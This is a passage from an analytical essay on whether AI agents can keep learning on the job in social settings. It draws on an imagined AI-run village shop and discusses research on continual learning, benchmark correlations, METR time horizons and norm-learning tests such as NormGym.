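Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton took the argument further in a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their prediction that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems." They want an agent to have one long stream of experience instead of many disconnected episodes, and to be rewarded for the results of its actions rather than a person's judgment of them in advance. In the shop, the agent would learn from whether a customer comes back, whereas today's training might use a rater's view of whether the reply sounded polite.

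*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, accepts the general direction but objects that an account built mainly on reinforcement learning leaves out learning from others through language, which is one of the main ways people learn. The objection is strong in the case of the town, where a neighbour who says "we don't haggle here" can save the agent months of lost sales.

Khurram Javed and Sutton give a theoretical reason why this learning could never stop. Their "big world" hypothesis is that the world always contains more than an agent can store, so the agent must keep adapting.

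Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers and the agent can remember the habits of 100. Each week a different hundred come in, ten times each, until everyone has had a turn and the cycle starts again. An agent that memorised 100 customers in training and then stopped learning would know what to do on one visit in ten. An agent that learned each customer's habits on the first visit, and forgot last week's customers to make room, would get nine visits in ten right. The second agent does better only because it keeps learning, even though the customers' habits never change.

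A botanist in a large enough forest would be in the same situation. But people make the world big in a way that trees don't. The baker may get an AI agent too, and a larger model in the shop would then have a more complicated rival to keep track of.

### Learning from a lost customer

In training with verifiable rewards, a model can attempt the same coding problem dozens of times from the same starting point, and the algorithm reinforces whatever the successful attempts did. The shop's feedback is much harder to use. It is sparse, because most dissatisfied customers leave without complaining. It is also late and ambiguous. A supplier who withdraws credit in March may be reacting to a late payment in January, or she may be short of cash herself. The agent can't go back and pay on time to find out, because the supplier remembers the late payment.

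Suppose 50% of new customers return if the agent refuses to haggle, and 60% return if it agrees. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the agent would need nearly 400 customers in each group. A computer can easily run 800 coding attempts, but a small town may not have 800 customers to experiment on. Customers would also talk to each other, so those who had paid full price would hear about the discounts.

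Much of this is also true of farming. A farmer gets one harvest a year, can't be sure whether the seed or the rain spoiled it, and can't repeat the same summer. Unlike the weather, people may hold an experiment against the learner who tried it. They may also explain what the learner did wrong, if asked, which Patel calls semantic feedback. Language models can understand such an explanation, so this part of the difficulty is mostly in retaining it.

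### Notes, long contexts and frequent retraining

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, agrees with much of Patel's diagnosis but thinks crude methods may be good enough. An agent could keep a long record of its work in its context and write notes for later use, and its developers could retrain it on recent experience weekly and eventually daily. In 2025 he gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was 2032. Kokotajlo expected automated programmers to speed up AI research, including research on this problem. Patel finds it very implausible that a system that can't learn as a child does could discover how to build one that can.

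A context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, fills up quickly. If the shop's messages and conversations come to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day, they fill a million-token window in 40 days. Models use a mechanism called attention to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the context roughly quadruples the computation. The newsletter Understanding AI predicts that this will become a fundamental limit on longer tasks relatively soon.

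Models may also use a long context badly. *Long context*, a page of technical notes, cites a Chroma Research test of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, that became less reliable as the input got longer. It also cites a finding that Llama 3 could effectively use only half of its 128,000-token window. These are old models, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

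Longer tasks needn't involve more learning, however. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An agent could therefore handle tasks ten times as long just by becoming more careful. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* also considers whether longer tasks need more specialised know-how that is hard to look up. It rates this as fairly unlikely for METR's tasks because models know the relevant fields well, though they don't know particular people such as the egg man.

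Byrnes thinks notes can't replace changes to a model's parameters. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines developers who remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text, then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks and room for notes. He predicts that the model still couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

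His reason is that a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors takes more steps than that for anyone who doesn't yet know what a matrix is. The parameters are the same on the next pass, so the model understands the notes it has written no better than it understood the textbook. A student changes as she reads, and after a few weeks she can understand a sentence that made no sense to her at first.

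Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment. A reader replied that a model can carry its conclusions from one pass to the next by writing them down, and that reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations it can absorb quickly. The reader conceded that current models are bad at this, but doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as linear algebra.

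The shop probably doesn't require it either. Its agent already has the concepts of rudeness, debt and a grudge from its training data. It lacks facts, such as who is whose cousin, but can understand each one at first reading. These facts are numerous and interact, so the notes could still become unmanageable. Collins would add that nobody can learn from a list of facts how to greet the egg man on a particular morning. But Byrnes's argument, even if sound, is about learning new concepts, and most of what a newcomer learns about a town is not new concepts.

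Retraining does change the parameters, but it can erase what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a tiny model might predict the discount a customer expects, in pounds, by adding one number if the customer is a regular and another if it is market day. It first learns that regulars expect £2 off on market day, and training raises both numbers from zero to 1. Then it learns that regulars expect nothing on other days, which lowers the first number to zero. Now it predicts only £1 for regulars on market day. Training on both facts together would have produced the values 0 and 2, which fit both.

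*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) makes the same point about real neural networks: a network that forgets one task while learning another can typically do both well if it is trained on them together. So the forgetting isn't usually caused by a lack of capacity. Developers can mix old data with new to reduce it, but they then have to store all the old data and repeat much of the training.

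Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, is meant to avoid most of that work. According to a reader who raised it in reply to Byrnes, a second network turns a model's recent experience directly into a small set of additions to its parameters, by estimating what a few thousand steps of training would have produced. Byrnes calls the idea cool but doesn't count it as real continual learning. A quick way to store facts might be enough for the shop.

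Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 reply to Patel that the gap is a matter of degree. People at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, which he considered similar to reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience (they have lower sample efficiency). Greenblatt thought they were improving at both.

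He also used a calculation to show how much sample efficiency matters. A human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ computing operations, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If models could learn as efficiently as the best people with a similar amount of computation, existing hardware would be enough for vastly superhuman AI. Since they can't, he expected developers to compensate with more computing power, more data, and skills that a model learns once and many copies of it can use.

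That should work well for Excel. It is less promising for learning to deal with the egg man, because a developer can't buy a thousand more years of dealings with him. Experience from other shops would help with suppliers in general, and Patel describes a proposal for agents to bring what they learn back to a shared model. He expects diminishing returns, since the millionth consultant will rarely see anything important that the others missed. But the millionth shop may be the only one in its town, so its agent may learn local customs that no other agent has seen. Its suppliers may also dislike having what they said about their debts go into a model their competitors use.

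### A scientist working alone

None of the central examples in this argument requires a society. Byrnes imagines a mathematics student with her books, Patel describes a biologist looking at a cell, and Ruthenis describes software agents that get lost in complicated programs.

Suppose a chemist spends two years alone at a polar station with one unreliable instrument. She learns that it reads high on cold mornings and that a certain rattle means a leak, and she forms habits she couldn't fully explain to a successor. A model with fixed parameters and a folder of notes would fall short of her for the same reasons as in the shop. But no one there forms an opinion of either of them, so by the definition used here the learning isn't socially embedded.

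If this view is right, there could still be a difference in kind, since more of the same training might never produce a model that keeps learning on the job. But the difference would lie in whether a model keeps learning, and a solitary task could require that too. A model that learned well on the job would not need a special theory of society to run the shop. Current models would have particular trouble among people because so much of what matters there is local, unwritten and soon out of date.

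However, the chemist can repeat a measurement as often as she likes, while the shop's agent has to judge which experiments its suppliers will forgive. That takes some understanding of people as well as a good memory. If a model with lasting memory did well at the polar station but kept offending suppliers in the town, the lack of learning on the job would not have been the whole problem.

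## The view that one general capability covers both

On one view, narrow and social tasks differ only in degree. An agent with a perfect memory might still not notice that it had annoyed the egg man, but on this view all it lacks is more of the ability that lets it find bugs. A more capable model would notice the annoyance, just as it would spot a subtler mistake in a program.

### Jokes and quarrels in the training data

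Supporters of this view can point out that no language model is purely a narrow learner, because each one, unlike AlphaZero, is first pretrained on human text. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes internet text as the output of human thinking, such as political argument and mathematical reasoning. A model that gets better at predicting the text therefore gets better at modelling that output. For example, knowing who insulted whom helps a model predict the next line of a quarrel between neighbours.

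Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice tests. Scores followed model size most closely on Ruin Names, in which a model picks the funniest small change to the name of a film or band. Size explained 52% of the variation there, but only 12% on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. Larger models seem to have picked up what people find funny more predictably than this kind of logic.

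Choosing the best of several jokes is still much easier than making one to a supplier who is short of cash. Pretraining also does not cover the town's unwritten customs. Even if a model starts out knowing a lot about people, later training on code may not add to that knowledge.

### Scores that rise together

Benchmark scores can be used to check whether different abilities improve together. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank in coding is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in mathematics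 as to its rank on another coding test.

Principal component analysis summarizes many scores with a few numbers. Suppose a graph has one point per model, with coding scores on the horizontal axis and mathematics scores on the vertical. If the points form a long, thin diagonal cloud, you can estimate both of a model's scores closely from its position along the cloud. The direction along the cloud's length is the first component. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. With 30 benchmarks the graph has 30 dimensions, but the idea is the same.

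In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation in benchmark scores. All the benchmarks listed for it have positive weights of similar size, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all of them. The second component is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The other components looked like noise.

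Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Psychologists have called this component general intelligence since 1904.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, go all the way and give each model *m* a single capability number *C*. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which determines how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones:

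$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They admit that no single number can capture what a model can do, but the simplification works surprisingly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

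### One ability, or many that developers pay for separately

Epoch describes two worlds that could produce these results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each ability.

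In the deep world, a developer who makes a model better at mathematics also makes it better at running the shop, whereas in the contingent world the developer has to train it in shopkeeping separately.

Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics. Performance can be uneven even within software, and *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* suggests that it depends partly on how close a task is to the training data. But Epoch also doubts that anything in principle limits how much developers can cover in training. If nothing does, models could keep improving at everything, as long as somebody pays for each improvement.

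### How unrelated abilities can correlate

Scores might rise together for the simpler reason that newer models use more computing power. Suppose a company releases three generations of models, with four models in each, and tests them on coding and tact. Each generation uses more computing power than the last, which adds 30 points to both scores. The two abilities are otherwise unrelated. In every generation, one model is good at both for its time, one only at coding, one only at tact, and one at neither.

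| Generation | Coding score | Tact score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 or 35 | 5 or 35 |
| Second | 35 or 65 | 35 or 65 |
| Third | 65 or 95 | 65 or 95 |

Within each generation, the correlation between coding and tact is zero, so models that code better are no more likely to be tactful. Across all twelve models, however, the rank correlation is 0.74, almost the same as Epoch's median, and the first component explains 86% of the variation. But if the company trained a third-generation model further on code alone, its coding score would rise and its tact would stay the same.

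Epoch AI warns about this problem. Its data on one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Two analyses have tried to remove the effect. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks and compared each score with the one predicted by the trend over time for that model's release date. After this adjustment, the first component still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, which reduced the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the agreement remained in both cases, so the passage of time probably doesn't fully explain it. But neither adjustment is complete, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in computing power, and models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality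 of their training data.

This criticism also weakens the general view only in part. If more computing power improved both tact and coding, developers could close the gap by building larger models. The difference would then be one of degree, even though the two abilities were unrelated. But we could not infer better tact from better code, and only an experiment that trains models on one and tests them on the other can settle whether that inference holds. The example also assumes that computing power improves tact, which correlations among benchmarks can't confirm unless some of the benchmarks measure tact.

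### Abilities that the tests leave out

Researchers disagree about how many components there are. The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks on 18 predefined abilities, points out that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one and Epoch found two. Kearns's data suggested five, or six after the adjustment for size. Krakauer found one dominant component, but once he removed it, two groups remained, one of hard mathematics and science and the other of simpler arithmetic and coding.

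In 2026 an extension of Epoch's index replaced the single number with four, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It placed the best models above every group of human experts in scientific knowledge but below the experts in abstract puzzles. However, only 6% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had scores, and identifying these four abilities required extra assumptions, such as that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last.

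Krakauer also suspects that the general factor is getting weaker. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that specialise in reasoning. If the drop held up, it would suggest that training on problems with checkable answers makes abilities less correlated. But the later group contained only four models, too few to confirm the trend.

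The ADeLe Team attributes much of the disagreement to factor analysis and similar techniques, which detect only differences between models and so miss an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. Suppose 40 models each ran a shop for a month, and every one lost its suppliers' trust and scored zero for trust. A researcher who added that test to the analysis would find the general factor as strong as before, even though every model had the same serious weakness.

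The result also depends on the choice of tests. The twelve benchmarks that Epoch lists for its first component cover science, mathematics, programming, puzzles and games, and none requires a model to deal with people who adapt to it. A school that examined its pupils only in mathematics, physics and chemistry would probably find a strong general factor, but the results wouldn't show which pupils could sing.

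The human evidence gives the general view some support. According to research that Krakauer cites, the general factor in people strongly predicts job performance across occupations. Many jobs depend on colleagues and customers, so tests that people take alone can predict how they will do among others. But, like the immigrants in Byrnes's example, everyone who takes these tests has already lived among other people, so we can't assume the same would hold for models.

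### Longer tasks and messier ones

The general view is also supported by the way models keep getting past what looked like limits. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured this progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, a doubling roughly every seven months. METR, where most of the team worked, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

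Old weaknesses also became less common. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and found that 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. This was true of only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a later model. But models still struggled without clear feedback, and they often didn't look for information they needed. Both weaknesses would cause trouble in a shop where dissatisfied customers leave without complaining.

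Real work is messier than a benchmark, so Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes on its own. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is what one would expect if messiness made tasks harder but not different in kind.

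Forecasts for a type of task depend greatly on whether its horizons are merely shorter or also grow more slowly. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, models would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, after eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years. If horizons for some type of task were only half as long, models would need one more doubling, or about seven months. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would need another 4.8 years. Even if dealing with people made horizons a hundred times shorter, the delay would be only four years, or less than two at the faster pace since 2024.

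*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* compares AI progress to Wright's law, which says that the cost of a product falls predictably as manufacturers make more of it. The cost falls faster for some products than for others, and models may likewise improve more slowly at real-world tasks than at software benchmarks.

The tasks in the messiness analysis were also fairly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. More importantly, no task involved another autonomous agent. Kwa and colleagues count coordinating or competing with others as a kind of messiness and say it would probably make tasks harder. But because no task had this feature, the analysis couldn't measure its effect on performance. It shows that models keep improving on tasks that are messy in other ways, but not whether they also improve on tasks where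 others react to what they do.

A few results come closer to testing how models act in society. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models were much better at tasks that involved defeating an opposing strategy. This slightly supports the general view, although people can remember and resent how they were treated, which a strategy in a test environment doesn't do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other fields, including driving, where other road users react. But it had to use an entirely different method for the data on Tesla's self-driving software, so that result is hard to compare with the others.

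METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizons as a measure of how much of a job a model can do. Most jobs require dealing with other people and have goals that a program can't score. Models also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. The horizons also compare models with newcomers to a project. On some real problems from Kwa and colleagues' own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results were in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 16-hour task would take someone who knew the project about one to three hours.

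The latest figures are also the least certain. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, because there are only about 230 and none takes longer than 30 hours. In another note, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require collaboration. So it isn't clear how well a model with a horizon of several months would work with others for that long.

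Competition makes such trends even harder to interpret. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and the difficulty of the test. They estimate that the best models' capability rises by about 0.55 units a year. On a fixed benchmark with a slope of 2, a year of progress would raise a model's score from 50% to 75%. But if the test is to win customers from the baker, and she upgrades her model whenever the shop does, the difficulty also rises by 0.55 and the score stays at 50%. Both agents might have become much better at business without either gaining a customer, so a flat score in a market wouldn't show that general capability had stopped helping.

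## Can models learn the customs of an unfamiliar community?

None of the benchmarks behind Epoch's general factor places a model in a community with its own customs, but researchers have begun to run such tests. Some check whether a model knows customs that people have written about, and others check whether it can work out unwritten ones after it joins the community. Collins would expect models to know the written customs and miss the unwritten ones. The results so far roughly match that expectation, though perhaps not for the reasons he gives.

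### Guessing what people find rude

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The team then asked language models to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

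GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. When the team rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the human ratings, GPT-4.5 still beat all but two of the 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of them, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

This comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average rating while participants gave only their own. If half the population rates singing on a bus at 2 and the other half at 6, the average is 4. A model that answers 4 is exactly right, while every participant misses by 2 points, even one who knows exactly how opinion is divided. Strimling and colleagues reply that a person's own rating is mostly an estimate of a shared standard, but they would also like to see people and models do the same task. Even so, GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91%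 of the variation in the average ratings, so text evidently contains a great deal of information about what Americans consider appropriate.

The models' mistakes often involved context. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, probably because people pictured prayers and hymns. All the models rated mumbling at the movies below 2, while people rated it 4, perhaps because it disturbs the audience less than other ways of talking. The models also tended to err in the same direction, so checking one model against another would often miss these errors.

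Models are much worse at predicting how customs differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, all four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and measured ratings was 0.23 to 0.33.

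The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. No model detected the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the questions were in Arabic. The models may lack this information, or the prompts may not have elicited it.

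If models struggle to tell two countries apart, they probably know little about the habits of a single town. Even knowing how people treat each other might not be enough for an AI shopkeeper, because customers might hold it to a stricter standard than the human manager it replaced. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated ways of dividing a sum of money as less appropriate when a language model made the division on someone's behalf than when a person did, especially if the division was stingy.

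### Fifty arbitrary rules

Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as an agent's ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust both how it behaves and how it sanctions others. Hadfield also worked on *NormGym*, which tests whether a newcomer can learn a community's rule and comply with it. The newcomer can only move or wait, so the test doesn't cover sanctioning others.

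The newcomer enters a simple grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. It has an errand with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has one hidden norm, from a set of 50 in four families:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
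| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes two steps to the left, then straight away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents in orange leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right door |

The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't rely on customs it has read about. Agents can break a norm, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation and earns only 10 for each goal. The residents follow scripts, and one ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see another agent being sanctioned.

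The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, writing down its best guess about the norm at every step. The team then freezes the newcomer's final guess and gives it three new errands in the café and three in a different building. They arrange each errand so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which makes it hard to comply by luck. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm. A program checks the moves, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion.

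| | Success in the café | Success in a new building | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four small open models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing it. Success fell only slightly in a new building, which suggests the stronger models had learned norms and not just routes through the café.

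The human score counts only the best result for each norm, because the aim was to check that people could solve the game. Fifty people tried two norms each from a selection of 25, so about four people attempted each one. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed about 88% of the time. The average participant could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5, or much better.

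For comparison, the team trained conventional reinforcement learning agents from scratch, one per norm, for a million steps each. The better of two designs succeeded in 12.7% of café episodes. Without penalties, these agents reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting. In about a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait, so they broke no norm but didn't reach their goal either.

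### Learning from a red cross

The language models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and losing points. The guesses improved most after a model's own violation, less after it saw someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most human participants reported relying on what they saw others do, or equally on that and their own violations.

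In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without being penalized, but it kept its theory until it was penalized itself.

Models also added rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules were spurious. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas that nobody enforced.

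These findings about guesses are less reliable than the success rates, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored the guesses, including its own. When 30 people reviewed a sample of 300 of its scores, they agreed with about 70% and disagreed with 14%. But they saw the model's score and its reasons first, which may have swayed them.

A careful learner would also change its mind less after a single compliant act than after a single sanction. Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that the bottom door is forbidden and that all three doors are allowed, and that residents choose at random among the allowed doors. A resident is 1.5 times as likely to leave by the left door if the bottom door is forbidden (1/2 against 1/3). After five residents have left by the left or right door, the newcomer should be about 88% sure that the bottom door is forbidden. One red cross at the bottom door would rule out the possibility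 that all three are allowed.

That doesn't account for GPT-5.6 Sol's result in the case of the 173 moves, because each unpunished move directly contradicted its theory. It also doesn't explain why models learned less from sanctions other agents received than from those they received themselves, since a red cross at the bottom door means the same thing whoever receives it.

### Training on some norms and testing on others

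*NormGym* also reports an attempt to train the missing ability into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. Training used 33 norms and testing used the other 17, with no family of norms in both sets. One training task was to choose a permitted move, and the other was to judge whether someone else's move would break the norm. The untrained model never succeeded in the full game with the held-out norms. The best version, trained on both tasks together, succeeded in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7%).

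The model had learned the exercises fairly well. Training only on judging other agents' moves raised its accuracy on held-out norms from 53.4% to 79.9%, where chance is 50%. But that version still never succeeded in the full game, and even the versions that did improve hardly revised their guesses after watching others.

This looks like training on a narrow exercise that doesn't carry over to a social setting, but the exercises also gave the model much more information than the full game does, as described below. Each exercise included a history of the episode, with every sanction the model had observed. The 4-billion-parameter model is also much smaller than Claude Opus 5, and the team say their training results may not apply to larger models.

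### Notes after each conversation

If models forget what they have seen, letting them take notes should help. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* tests this with six small models, using customs from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each scenario, a model talks to a simulated local to get something it wants. The local is supposed to grant the request only if the model follows the relevant custom, and must not explain the custom.

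In the most successful set-up, the learner receives its reputation score (from −1 to 1) after each conversation, writes down the customs it thinks it has discovered, and consults these notes in later, similar conversations. All six models did better with notes than without. Gemma4-E4B's average rose from 0.13 to 0.34, and Qwen3-8B's from −0.17 to 0.01. Another set-up, in which the learner updated its memory at every turn, was less reliable and slightly lowered the scores of both Llama models. The team suspect that frequent updates amplify noise.

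Most of the improvement came the second time a model encountered a scenario. The notes also helped in new scenarios, by 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B. However, these are real customs that people have written about, so the score may have prompted the models to recall something they had read. The team therefore reversed some customs, for instance by requiring respect for children instead of seniors. Over 15 such scenarios, notes raised Gemma4-E4B's average from −0.42 to −0.03. This is some evidence that the model learned new customs, although the sample is small and the model still offended about as often as it pleased.

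The score also depends on the judge, which was the same model that played the local. Human reviewers accepted 55 of the 60 judgements they checked. In the worst case, wrongly giving a 1 instead of a −1 in the other 5 would raise the average by 0.17, nearly as much as Gemma4-E4B gained from its notes. The average would shift this much only if the mistakes were consistent, since random ones would mostly cancel out. When Qwen3-32B played both the local and the judge, reviewers accepted only 73% of the judgements. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites evidence that models can inherit culturally skewed norms and that model judges vary in reliability. In the experiment on customs, the judge was at least told which custom to look for.

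In *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, Luo (2026) changed a model's parameters instead of giving it notes. The 7-billion-parameter model practised coordination tasks, such as planning a birthday party on a tight budget, and was then trained on what had happened. It went from passing 17 of 45 episodes to passing 29, slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 27. The share of subgoals it completed rose from 44% to 58%.

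The model improved on all five of Luo's main measures, but these overlap. For example, at least 40% of the overall diagnostic score comes directly from the share of subgoals completed. Luo reports no human check of the automatic scores on this benchmark. The tasks, such as planning a party, are also familiar, so the results show that a small model can get better at them, but not whether it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar community.

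Luo's comparisons suggest that social feedback needs careful filtering. Standard reinforcement learning on the same kind of experience lowered the pass rate from the untrained model's 38% to 22%. When Luo allowed less reliable feedback into the full method's training data, the pass rate dropped to zero.

### Why the models fail

A representational difference would mean that models lack some concept they need for social life. They do seem to have the idea of a norm. The prompt in *NormGym* explains the red crosses and asks the model to work out the group's norm, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually follows the norm once told what it is.

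If models had trouble with social relationships in particular, one might also expect them to do worse on the more social norms. Access and procedure norms concern only where, when and how an agent moves, while coordination and allocation norms depend on other agents or on social groups. The team's results for each family in the café give these success rates:

| | Access and procedure | Coordination and allocation |
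|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 28% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on the more social norms, Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. The more social norms also differ from the others in other ways. For example, a zigzag queue is harder to describe than a forbidden door. But in these results, the models showed no consistent weakness on rules that involve other agents.

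Models may instead be poor at learning from anything they only watch, whether or not it involves people. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored 173 counterexamples to its theory, much as a scientist might if she noticed only the results of her own experiments. A version of the game with the same evidence but no people would help test this explanation.

The way the game presents evidence could also explain much of the result. The model's written memory records where everyone was over the last ten steps, but marks only the newcomer's own sanctions. The prompt also includes a notice when the newcomer has just been sanctioned, and the memory keeps up to five of the newcomer's older sanctions. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red cross in the current picture, and the model has no record of it one step later unless it mentioned the sanction in its reasoning or guess.

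Models may therefore have learned more from their own violations partly because the game reminded them of those violations. The memory format doesn't fully explain the 173 ignored moves, because about three happened at every step and the model could see the current picture each time. But it could easily explain why models learned less from other agents' sanctions. Memory is also a plausible explanation because small models improved with notes, although the notes mostly helped them learn from feedback on their own behaviour. Researchers could test this by adding everyone's sanctions to the written record and making it longer, which would be much simpler than designing a new kind of training.

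*NormGym* acknowledges that real communities are more complicated than those in its game, where norms never change, sanctions are public and immediate, and residents follow scripts. The residents don't revise their opinion of the newcomer, so the game lacks the adaptation that makes learning socially embedded.

Another simplification is that a violation loses the newcomer points but has no lasting consequences. When the test begins, the residents have forgotten everything the newcomer did in its 200 practice steps, whereas the shop's suppliers would remember.

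## Does training on narrow tasks carry over to social ones?

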